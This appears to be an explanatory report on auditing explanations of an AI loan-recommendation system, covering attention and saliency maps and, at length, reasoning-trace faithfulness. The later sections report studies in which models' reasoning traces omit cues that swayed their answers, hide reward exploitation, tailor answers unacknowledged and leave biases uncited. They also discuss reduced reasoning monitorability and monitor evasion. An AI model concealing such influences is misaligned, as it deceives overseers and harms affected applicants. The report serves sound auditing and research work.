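Before computing anything, the auditor can ask which layers and heads the map shows, and whether the analyst averaged them or took the maximum. The auditor can also ask whether the analyst recorded the weights for one generated token, such as "refuse", or for every word in the trace, and whether the analyst left out the first token and rescaled the rest. The auditor should also ask whether the analyst fixed these choices before seeing the maps. If the lender can't answer, the map is unusable as evidence because nobody can reproduce it. If the lender can answer, the auditor should redraw the map with a few other reasonable choices. If income is darkest only under the lender's choices, the map mainly reflects those choices.

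The next check compares the model's attention weights with uniform ones. A lender that trained its own small model can retrain it with equal weights, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did. If the model performs just as well, the learned weights contribute little, and there is little point in using them as an explanation. Few lenders could retrain a large language model, so the auditor might instead force the heads on the map to use equal weights while the model runs, and see whether recommendations change across a few hundred applications. If hardly any do, the map shows heads that the recommendations don't depend on. A big change is harder to interpret, because the model never learned to work with equal weights and may simply have broken down.

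Such a test also needs confirmation that the intervention changed the attention. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes experiments on small generative language models that confirmed a shift of 16% to 24% of the attention before testing for changes in behaviour. Without that confirmation, an unchanged recommendation could just mean that the auditor's software had failed.

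A third check is to repeat the training with different random seeds and compare the maps. A lender that rents its model can't do this because it doesn't control the training, but one that has trained an existing model further on its own loan data can repeat that last stage. If the maps differ, an update to the model could also move the dark patch from income to employer without changing any decisions, so the lender would need a new map and new tests for every version. The differences don't prove that any of the maps is unfaithful, since two models may reach the same decisions in different ways.

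The most informative check is to delete the highlighted input and measure how the model's output changes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the drop in the log probability of the model's original answer. If the probability of refusal falls from 90% to 30% when the auditor removes the darkest field, the drop is about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. The auditor needs the same figure for other fields, including pale ones and some chosen at random, because a drop of 1.1 means little if removing the applicant's phone number causes the same drop. The lender's model writes a trace before its recommendation, so the auditor should run the model, including the trace, several times on each version of the form and compare how often it recommends refusal.

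*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) reports a deletion test on a system that predicts which laws apply to a legal case from a description of it. The system presents the sentences that receive the most attention as its explanation. The design favours attention as an explanation because the model encodes each sentence separately, so sentences aren't mixed before the attention step.

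| Dataset | Prediction disappeared without the highlighted sentences | Prediction remained with only the highlighted sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Indian criminal cases | 43% | 71% |
| European human rights cases | 12% | 90% |

In the human rights cases, the highlighted sentences were nearly always enough for the prediction but rarely necessary, probably because long case descriptions repeat themselves. An auditor who saw only the 90% figure might think the explanation was almost complete, although the rest of the text led to the same result in 88% of predictions. Results for randomly chosen sentences would make these figures easier to judge, since random sentences from a repetitive text might often be enough too.

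Deleting a field can also mislead. Removing income from the worked example splits all the attention between the postcode and employer, so their weights rise from 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.67 and 0.33. The refusal score triples, from 0.72 to about 2.17. An auditor who recorded only the size of the change would conclude that income was decisive, but the score rose because the postcode now counts for more. Removing the postcode instead cuts the score to 0.15. The auditor should therefore record the direction of each change and test several fields.

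Bastings and Filippova also warn that an input with a part removed may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output may change for that reason alone. Replacing €1,900 with other realistic incomes avoids most of this problem. Swapping in real postcodes from other areas would also catch a model trained to hide its reliance on the postcode, because the swap measures the effect on the recommendation and doesn't depend on the attention weights.

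### What a pass would allow the lender to claim

Suppose the lender documents its choices, the map looks similar under other reasonable choices, and the deletion test goes well on 300 randomly selected applications. The lender could then write: "In 270 of 300 applications, changing the field marked darkest on the map altered the probability of refusal more than changing a randomly chosen field did." A supervisor can check that statement. It applies to one version of the model, one way of drawing the map and the kind of applications in the sample.

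The test still wouldn't show whether the postcode affects the recommendations. It establishes that dark fields tend to matter, but the officer needs to know that pale fields don't. To show that, the lender would have to change the pale fields as well and find that the recommendations stay the same. Those results would then be the evidence, and the map would add almost nothing to them.

An untested map can still help an auditor decide what to test first. If any head gives the postcode a high weight when the model generates the word "refuse", the auditor has good reason to test the postcode early, but the absence of such a head doesn't justify skipping the test.

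## Testing a saliency map

The lender's saliency map is more relevant to the officer's claim than its attention map, but the file doesn't identify the method used to calculate the scores. Two methods can give the postcode very different scores for the same refusal, even when neither contains a mistake.

### Four common methods

Each of these methods explains a number S that the model produces. For the lender, S could be a score that rises as refusal becomes more likely. Some methods compare the application with a *baseline*, a reference input that stands for missing information.

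| Method | Question it answers | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How would S respond to a tiny change in this input? | None |
| Integrated gradients | How much does this input contribute to the difference between S here and S at the baseline? | One reference input, often all zeros |
| SHAP | How much does S change, on average, when the model learns this input's real value? | Usually a sample of other inputs, such as the training data |
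| Grad-CAM | Which regions of an image raise S? | None |

The gradient for input i is a derivative:

Eᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

A gradient measures only how the model's output responds to small changes in an application. If the model refuses everyone with an income below €2,150, a few euros more make no difference to an applicant with an income of €1,900. Income can then have a gradient near zero even though it decided the case.

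Integrated gradients looks further afield. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the application x, averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the result by the distance travelled:

Eᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to the difference between S at the application and S at the baseline, a property called *completeness*. Their meaning depends heavily on the baseline, and two baselines can give the same income correct scores with opposite signs. In a simple model, each extra euro of income might lower the refusal score by 0.001. With a baseline of zero, the applicant's €1,900 gets a score of −1.9, so income seems to count in the applicant's favour. With a baseline of €2,400, the average income, it gets +0.5 and seems to count against the applicant.

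The formula also gives a score of exactly zero to any field whose value is the same in the application and the baseline. If an analyst left the applicant's own postcode in the baseline, the map would show the postcode in white no matter how the model used it.

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players:

φᵢ = Σ_T [|T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

Here T is any group of fields that excludes field i, |T| is its size, d is the number of fields, and v(T) is the model's output when only the fields in T have their real values. In effect, SHAP fills in the fields one by one in every possible order and averages how much the output changes when field i gets its real value.

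SHAP can reveal an influence that single deletions miss. For example, a model might set S to 1 if income is low or if the postcode is on a list. If an applicant meets both conditions, deleting either field alone leaves S at 1, so a map based on single deletions scores both fields at zero. SHAP gives each field 0.5, because whichever field is added first raises S from 0 to 1, and each comes first in half of the orderings.

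The analyst still has to choose what replaces an unknown field. One option is to use values from applicants in general, and another is to use values typical of applicants who have the same values in the known fields. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two options agree only if the fields are independent. Under the second option, a postcode that the model doesn't use can still get a high score because it helps predict the missing income.

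Grad-CAM is mainly for image models. It uses the last convolutional layer, which holds a set of coarse grids Aₖ, each recording where in the image the network detected some pattern:

wₖ = average of ∂S/∂Aₖ over all positions in the grid

map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ)

Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which removes any region that counts against the prediction. The lender has little use for Grad-CAM unless its model reads scanned documents, but an assessor of medical devices will see it often.

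For a language model, the analyst typically scores each of the numbers that represent a token and adds up the scores. A small change to the numbers for a postcode doesn't produce another real postcode, so the gradient measures the effect of a rather artificial change.

### Scrambling what the model learned

If a saliency map explains what a model has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests based on this idea.

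The *parameter-randomisation test* replaces a trained model's weights with random numbers and computes the map again for the same input. The *cascading* version starts with the layer nearest the output and works back towards the input until the whole model is random, which took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs. The *layer-by-layer* version randomises a single layer while the others keep their trained weights, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

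In the *label-randomisation test*, researchers shuffled the correct answers in the training data and trained a new model on them. The model memorised the meaningless answers, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training data but doing no better than guessing on new images. The researchers compared its saliency maps with those of a model trained on the true answers. If a map of a medical scan looks the same when the model was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

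They compared the maps using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the inputs identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They calculated it both with and without the plus and minus signs of the scores. They also used SSIM, which compares the visual structure of two pictures, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. They confirmed that unrelated random maps scored close to zero.

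| Method | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changed substantially in both tests | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed in both tests | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation, a gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network | The map hardly changed when the weights were random, and still highlighted most of the digit when the labels were | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the previous method by Grad-CAM | The map hardly changed when the weights were random | Fail |
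| Integrated gradients, and gradient multiplied by input | The signs changed almost at once, but the outline of the object remained visible | Mixed |

One example used an X-ray from a contest on estimating children's bone age. The guided backpropagation maps from the trained model and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.

The failing methods produced images much like the output of an *edge detector*, software that traces sharp transitions in an image without any model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues showed how this can happen in a very small network, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. That pattern changes at an edge but stays the same across a uniform area. Objects have edges, so the result looks as if the model has detected the object. A reader who already expects the model to rely on that region will probably accept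 the map.

The mixed result for integrated gradients arises because the method multiplies gradients by the input's distance from the baseline, which the model's weights don't affect. On a loan application, a rent far above the baseline could get a large score under almost any weights, including random ones.

### A worked example

An auditor can run the same test on a loan application. Suppose the lender's map ranks five fields. The auditor scrambles the model's weights and ranks the fields again.

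| Field | Rank before | Rank after | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Older loan | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Rent | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Employer | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Postcode | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's correlation for n fields is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9

Scrambling the model removes what it learned about loans, yet the saliency map stays almost the same. The map therefore hardly depends on what the model learned, and it fails the test. The pale shading on the postcode is not evidence of how the trained model treats postcodes.

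With only five fields, though, two unrelated rankings would correlate at 0.9 or more one time in 24. The auditor should therefore repeat the test on, say, a hundred applications, with several different scrambles, and average the correlations.

### Criticism of the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images had distorted the results of earlier sanity checks. In a standard picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. A map from a random model may highlight the digit because nothing else is there, and the map from the trained model should highlight it too. The two maps are then similar even if the saliency method works perfectly.

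Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the trained model has to use a specific part of the image. In one, they pasted two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the correct answer. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained model but both photographs for the random one, so it passed the test. The plain gradient also passed. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a good map must depend on the model, but they conclude that the test may be too easy to help anyone choose between methods.

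Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test favors noisy maps. Two maps of random dots have almost nothing in common, so a method that produces random dots gets an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks are quite noisy, which may partly explain why they do well on the test. When Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring regions of photographs and measured the drop in the model's output, guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients.

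They also showed that scrambling can leave much of a model intact. Many networks have *skip connections*, which carry information past a layer unchanged. After they scrambled one layer of such a network, its outputs still correlated strongly with the original ones. A faithful map should then stay similar too, and a low similarity would count against it. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether scrambling affects the map at all, and never to rank the methods that pass. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) follows this advice and treats the test as one diagnostic among several.

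The verdict also depends on the model. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, scored how strongly maps changed for three systems that locate objects in photographs. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on one system and 1 on another. The system where it scored 7 lacks the component that guided backpropagation modifies, so the method is a plain gradient there. A lender therefore can't cite a published pass for its method, and someone has to run the test on the lender's own model.

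### Results on transformers and text

Most of these experiments used older image networks. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, got a more favourable result for integrated gradients on text. They scrambled BERT, a transformer they had trained to judge whether film reviews were positive, and the similarity between the maps from before and after fell to around zero. On images, the outline of the object survived unless they skipped the step that multiplies by the distance from the baseline. They suggest that this step matters less for text because positive and negative values cancel out when the analyst adds up the numbers for each token. They recommend computing maps with and without the step.

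This is encouraging for the lender, but BERT only sorted reviews into two classes. The lender's model writes a trace first, and the map may cover only the step at which it generates "refuse". By then the trace already mentions low income, so much of the score could go to the model's own words instead of the form. An auditor should ask whether the analyst also scored the trace and what happened to the trace's share of the score.

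Recent tests on vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images, show that the choice of similarity measure can easily change the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a model for medical images with a built-in map. After complete scrambling, the old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means the same pattern of scores. But their rank correlation was negative, and the top tenth of the image regions overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is typically high for smooth maps without negative scores. For example, the scores 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the same scores in reverse order. A provider that reported only cosine similarity could make a good map look bad, or hide a real change between two versions of a model.

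A map can also be insensitive to changes in only part of the model. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* tested LeGrad, an explanation method for transformers. Scrambling only the last block of layers changed the predicted disease in between a third and two thirds of the images, yet the maps' correlation with the originals stayed above 0.93. The maps did change once the scrambling reached the whole model. They evidently reflected something in the model, but not the step that turned it into a decision.

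A map also doesn't fail just because it looks like an edge detector's output. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) scrambled a model whose maps looked like that and found a correlation of only 0.278 between the maps from before and after, across 100 photographs. The regions the maps selected hardly overlapped.

Label randomisation is rarer because it requires training a second model. *Hierarchical embedding attention for overall survival prediction in lung cancer* applied it to a system that reads clinical reports. Attention maps from the model trained on the true survival times and from one trained on shuffled times had an average cosine similarity of 0.578. The paper calls this a substantial difference, but the figure is hard to judge without knowing how similar the maps of two unrelated reports would be.

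### Why passing is not enough

A map that ignores the model's weights can't explain what the model learned, so passing the test is necessary, at least when scrambling the weights changes the model's behaviour. But almost any map that depends on the weights will pass. If an analyst reversed the scores of a perfectly faithful map, so that the most important field came last, the reversed map would still change after scrambling and pass the test, even though it would rank the fields wrongly for every applicant.

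Saliency maps also have a limit that sensitivity testing cannot remove. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that the scores from a family of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can be no better than random guessing for predicting how a model responds to a change.

The proof assumes that the method is complete, as defined above, and *linear*. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's effect. The class of possible models must include functions made of a few straight pieces, which neural networks can easily represent. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user cares about. The theorem covers continuous inputs such as income, but Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for inputs with many separate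 values, which would probably include postcodes.

Under these assumptions, any rule for reading the scores satisfies:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In the lender's case, *sensitivity* is the share of real influences that the rule detects, and *specificity* is the share of harmless fields that it clears. Each is measured in the worst case over all possible models. A rule guaranteed to detect 90% of the influences can be guaranteed to clear at most 10% of the harmless fields, which is no better than flagging 90% of all fields at random.

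A feature can score zero and still influence the decision. Suppose a model uses only income. Completeness requires income's score to equal the difference between S at the applicant's income and S at the baseline. If S is 0.6 at €1,900 and also 0.6 at a baseline of €2,400, income scores zero. Yet S might fall to 0.2 at €2,150, in which case a modest raise would have got the applicant the loan. Such a curve would be odd for income but could be natural for age. The compliance officer is therefore mistaken in reading a score near zero as no influence. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published study of clinical trials that drew the same conclusion from SHAP values.

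The theorem allows some maps to be accurate. If the lender's model were linear, these methods would describe it correctly, and a trained network might be simple enough for the scores to be useful. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, including one on credit approval. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and compared the scores with the networks' actual responses to changed inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but all the methods did poorly on images.

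*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, which applies even to very simple functions if some of their inputs are correlated. It proposes scoring groups of inputs together. The lender would then get one score for income, employer and postcode combined, which might be more faithful but would not isolate the postcode's effect.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with changed inputs. For a model with ten inputs and an output that can't change faster than they do, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the influences that matter, with no false alarms. An influence matters if changing the inputs by 5% moves the output by more than 1%. The lender receives about 20,000 applications a year, and that many runs is feasible for most models. An auditor interested only in the postcode needs far fewer.

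### Maps of medical images

Medical images allow a further check, because experts can mark where the disease is. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues compared maps from eight saliency methods with expert markings on chest X-rays. They scored each map from 0 to 1, with a high score when the map's highest values fell inside the marked area. For comparison, they averaged the markings on earlier patients' X-rays into one picture and used it for every new patient. They also trained separate networks to locate the disease.

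| Condition | Eight saliency methods | Same average picture for every patient | Network trained to locate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.142 | 0.404 |
| Pneumonia | 0.160 to 0.519 | 0.465 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients, clearly beat the average picture. Most of the maps were therefore no better at showing a doctor where to look than a picture that doesn't depend on the patient. But XRAI failed the parameter-randomisation test for both collapsed lungs and pneumonia. Guided backpropagation passed for both, and the plain gradient passed only for pneumonia.

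Arun and colleagues set a useful pass mark by measuring the average similarity of 50 random pairs of maps from different X-rays. A map passes if scrambling the model's weights makes it less similar to the original than this average. This is more meaningful than a fixed threshold because some methods always produce similar maps.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared how well seven saliency methods and three radiologists located ten conditions. Two other radiologists marked the correct areas. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. On average, its overlap with the correct area was 26.6% lower than the three radiologists', and its highest point fell inside that area 29.4% less often. It did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% lower, but it beat the radiologists on two conditions.

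Their results for medical devices such as tubes and wires show that a model's accuracy is not enough reason to trust its map. The model was excellent at detecting these devices, but Grad-CAM's highest point was on the device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM may do even worse on three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps and found that 37 highlighted the right slice of the scan and none pointed to the core of the lesion.

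A map can highlight the wrong place and still be faithful to the model. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube, so a model may rely on the tube, and a faithful map would highlight it. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or the method is at fault. A map can also highlight the lesion while the model relies on something else. A manufacturer that wants to claim "the model looks at the lesion" therefore needs both expert markings and evidence that the map is faithful. *Explainable fine-grained feature enhancement framework for strawberry diagnostic decision making*, a paper on plant disease, withdrew a claim of this kind because it had tested only whether its maps followed the model.

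A saliency map for a medical scan can be checked against the location of a lesion, but a loan application has no equivalent. If a loan officer agrees that income should matter most, that shows only that the map is plausible.

### Testing the lender's map

The auditor should first get the method and its settings in writing, including the software version, the number S that the map explains, the baseline, how the analyst filled in missing fields, whether the map shows signs, and how token scores became field scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting these details. The auditor should then recompute the map with other reasonable baselines and check whether the postcode stays white.

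The auditor should next run the cascading version of parameter randomisation on the lender's own model. At each step, the auditor should confirm that the recommendations have changed, because an unchanged map means little if the model still behaves as before. Ideally, the auditor should compare signed ranks as well as the overlap between the top fields, and set the pass mark in advance, based on how similar the maps for different applicants are. A lender that rents its model can't randomise the weights, so unless the supplier runs the test, the file should state that nobody has.

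The deletion test works much as it does for an attention map, except that the auditor can check the whole ranking. They replace the fields one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and record S after each step. S should fall faster than it does when they replace the fields in random order. If the analyst made the map by deleting fields, the auditor should use different replacement values, since otherwise the test partly repeats the calculation it is meant to check.

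The most useful test of the officer's claim is to plant a known influence. The lender makes a copy of its model and trains it to refuse applications from certain postcodes. If the model is rented, the lender can put this rule in the prompt instead. After confirming that the altered model follows the rule, the analyst computes saliency maps for affected applicants with the same settings as before. If the postcode stays white, the method can't detect the problem, and the white postcode in the original file is worthless as evidence. If it turns dark, the lender should try weaker versions, such as a rule that affects only borderline applicants, because success with an obvious rule doesn't guarantee that the method would find a subtle one that the model learned by itself.

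Finally, the map should be stable when the application barely changes. The auditor can raise the income from €1,900 to €1,905, or swap the order of two fields, and check that S stays about the same. If the scores change a lot, the map is too unstable to support a statement about this applicant. Stability alone is weak evidence, however, because a map can be stable even when the model has learned nothing. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that their stability measure hardly changed when they scrambled the image model.

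## Testing whether a reasoning trace leaves out what influenced the answer

An auditor can test a reasoning trace much as they would test a saliency map, by adding a known influence and checking whether it shows up. In a *cue test*, the auditor adds a piece of information, the *cue*, to inputs and looks at the cases where it changes the model's answer. If the traces in those cases often leave out the cue, the lender's compliance officer can't infer much from a trace that doesn't mention the postcode.

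### How the cue test works

The cue has to point to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. The test then has four steps:

1. Run every input without the cue and record the answer.
2. Run every input again with the cue, and record the answer and the trace.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moved to the one the cue points to.
4. Count the traces in those cases that say the cue had an influence.

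The *acknowledgement rate* is that count as a share of the cases kept:

acknowledgement rate = traces that acknowledge the cue's influence / answers that moved to the cue

The tester drops the cases in which the answer stayed the same because a trace that ignores the cue there may be entirely accurate.

Some answers would have moved anyway because of the randomness in the model's output. To estimate how many, the tester runs the inputs a second time without the cue and counts the answers that move in the same direction. The cue had no part in those changes, so a trace that doesn't mention it is not at fault, and counting such cases makes the traces look worse than they are. If A traces acknowledge the cue, M answers moved with the cue and C moved without it, then:

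corrected rate = A / (M − C)

The correction assumes that no trace blames the cue for a change that happened by chance.

### The lender's test

Suppose an auditor draws 400 applications that the lender's system recommends approving, and adds to each a note from a branch employee who expects a refusal. The lender's policy gives such opinions no weight, so the note should not affect the recommendation. With the note added, the system recommends refusal in 80 cases, and the note appears as a reason against the applicant in 30 of those 80 traces. The acknowledgement rate is 30/80, or 37.5%.

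With only 80 cases, the true rate could be quite different. The *Wilson interval* is a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion p from n cases:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96, and the interval runs from about 28% to 48%. To narrow it to about five points either side, the auditor would need roughly 360 changed recommendations, which would take about 1,800 applications if the note still changes one recommendation in five.

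Suppose the auditor reruns the 400 applications without the note and the system recommends refusal in 12 of them. The corrected rate is 30/68, or 44%. The control raises the lender's rate somewhat, but more than half of the influenced traces still don't acknowledge the note.

The auditor should also report how many applicants this affects. In 50 of the 400 cases (12.5%), the recommendation changed and the trace didn't acknowledge the note. The acknowledgement rate alone could mislead a supervisor because it doesn't measure how often the system follows irrelevant notes. A system that follows them constantly could do a lot of harm even with a rate of 80%, and one that almost never follows them does little harm even if its traces never mention them.

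### Results from planted cues

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for reasoning traces in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as a positional pattern in the answers to the sample questions. The models' answers shifted, but their traces didn't mention the pattern.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length before answering. They added six kinds of cue to multiple-choice questions and, according to Young, found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces without an acknowledgement tended to be longer than traces with one, so a long trace can still be incomplete. When further training taught models to exploit a cue for reward, they mentioned doing so in their traces less than 2% of the time.

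Like the comparison of traces and final answers described earlier, Young's test used 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and six kinds of cue, each pointing to a wrong option. It took 41,832 runs. Young minimized sampling randomness but did not rerun the questions without a cue to measure how often answers changed by chance. One kind of cue only reordered the options, so it added no text for a trace to acknowledge. The other five changed 10,276 answers. Young then used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether each trace relied on the cue. Overall, 69.7% were judged to do so, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

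| Cue | What the model was told | Answers that moved | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag in the question gives this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automated grading system expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
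| Unethical information | This option comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Young speculates that training teaches models to flag rule-breaking but also to reason independently, which conflicts with admitting that they deferred to a professor. Whatever the cause, the difference between cues makes it hard to summarize a model's acknowledgement rate in a single figure. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grader cue 96.4% of the time and the professor's opinion only 24.2% of the time. A lender using this model could accurately file either figure as its acknowledgement rate.

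Buying a larger model may not help. Size explained only about 7% of the variation in scores among the models Young tested, and two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen and colleagues' test. Young's cues were more explicit, the company hosting the model may have updated it between the tests, and the judges may have applied different criteria. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap is due to the model.

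### Cues that arrive through tools

In most of these tests, the cue is in the user's message. A lender's system may instead get much of its information from *tools*, such as a program that fetches a credit report or the applicant's form. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the cue's location affects how faithful the reasoning trace is.

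The researchers gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how to vote on resettling refugees in a county, along with information about the user's political or ethical views. This information was either a plain summary of the views or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer them. They tested the same text in the user's message and in the result of a tool call. To reduce the number of answers the model would have given anyway, they counted only cases where it took no firm position without this information. A trace passed only if it stated the decision to tailor the answer to the user's views; mentioning the views was not enough.

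For all 15 models, traces passed less often when the information came through a tool, by 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and up to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Traces also passed less often with raw material than with a summary. The models could read the raw material, since all 11 that took a separate comprehension test identified the person's side more than 80% of the time.

The lender's postcode resembles the harder conditions in this experiment because it may reach the model through a tool, and nothing on the form explains what it implies about the neighbourhood. An auditor who plants an obvious note in the main prompt may therefore measure a higher acknowledgement rate than the lender's traces would show for a postcode.

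Telling a model to be more open does not reliably solve the problem. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap in unacknowledged influence between user messages and tools on seven models and widened it on four. For four of the seven models where the gap narrowed, it did so mainly because unacknowledged influence from user messages increased. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap only slightly.

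They also tested whether another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, could detect the tailored answers. It scored 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Showing it the trace as well as the answer raised its score by at most 0.02 for cues in user messages and made no detectable difference for cues from tools.

### The newest commercial models

Most of the models in these tests are open-weight, and a lender may well use a newer commercial one. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. That is a reason not to assume that traces become more informative as models improve. It isn't evidence that a lender's system hides postcodes. OpenAI notes that its evidence that such models could evade monitors comes largely from tests in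 which it instructed them to, and a lender's system has no such instruction.

Anthropic is more positive about Claude Opus 4.8, whose written reasoning it calls "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". But reasoning can reflect later behavior without acknowledging everything that influenced it. A trace that ends by arguing for refusal matches the refusal that follows, even if the postcode led the model to argue that way and the trace doesn't mention it.

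When a provider releases only summaries of a model's reasoning, a cue test measures the model and the summariser together. This is acceptable if the lender files summaries, because the auditor should test the kind of text in the file. The result would not apply to the raw traces.

### Contradictory answers without a planted cue

Planted cues are artificial. Few loan applications contain a professor's opinion, and a model might treat one differently from ordinary information. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting cues.

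They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes/no questions that ask for the same comparison in opposite directions, such as whether film X came out later than film Y and whether Y came out later than X. One answer must be yes and the other no. They collected ten answers to each question from every model and flagged a pair if it met three conditions:

- The model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other.
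- Across all questions of that type, its answers leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question it usually got wrong was the one where this lean favoured the wrong answer.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina. In its trace, the model compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents and again answered no, this time incorrectly. Each trace sounds reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the model leaned towards no and wrote an argument to fit.

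The share of all question pairs that were flagged was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Because these are shares of all pairs, they are not comparable with acknowledgement rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could acknowledge only 25% of the cues that changed its answers and still contradict itself in very few pairs, because a bias towards yes or no seldom decided its answers.

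Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a change in wording might instead make the model recall different facts. They think this is less likely because models sometimes changed the facts for only one version of a question, and because the lean was partly detectable inside a model before it began to reason. They have not established the cause. They also collected many more answers from eight models with low rates, and on average 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions, so some of the lowest rates may be partly noise.

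An auditor could adapt this method by asking the lender's system whether to approve an application and, in a separate run, whether to refuse it. If the system answers no to both and gives a sensible argument each time, its traces can support either outcome. The auditor should repeat each question several times, since a single contradiction could occur by chance.

### Factors missing from traces in loan decisions

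Another objection is that multiple-choice questions differ from real decisions. An exam question has a correct answer, so a model that follows a misleading cue has to argue for something false. In a loan decision near the approval threshold, the model can give true reasons for either approval or refusal, so it can more easily leave out whatever else influenced it.

The most relevant evidence is in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, the source of the earlier example with the sentence about religion. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. They used a language model to generate attributes that might affect decisions, then created two versions of each application meant to differ only in one attribute. They compared how many decisions flipped in each direction, because random flips should go both ways about equally often. They counted an attribute as unacknowledged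 if the difference was statistically significant and the traces cited it in at most 30% of the flipped decisions.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its traces cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped decisions. Five of the seven models favoured women by 1.7 to 2.8 points, usually without citing gender. Three models favoured applicants with better English by 2.1 to 4.8 points.

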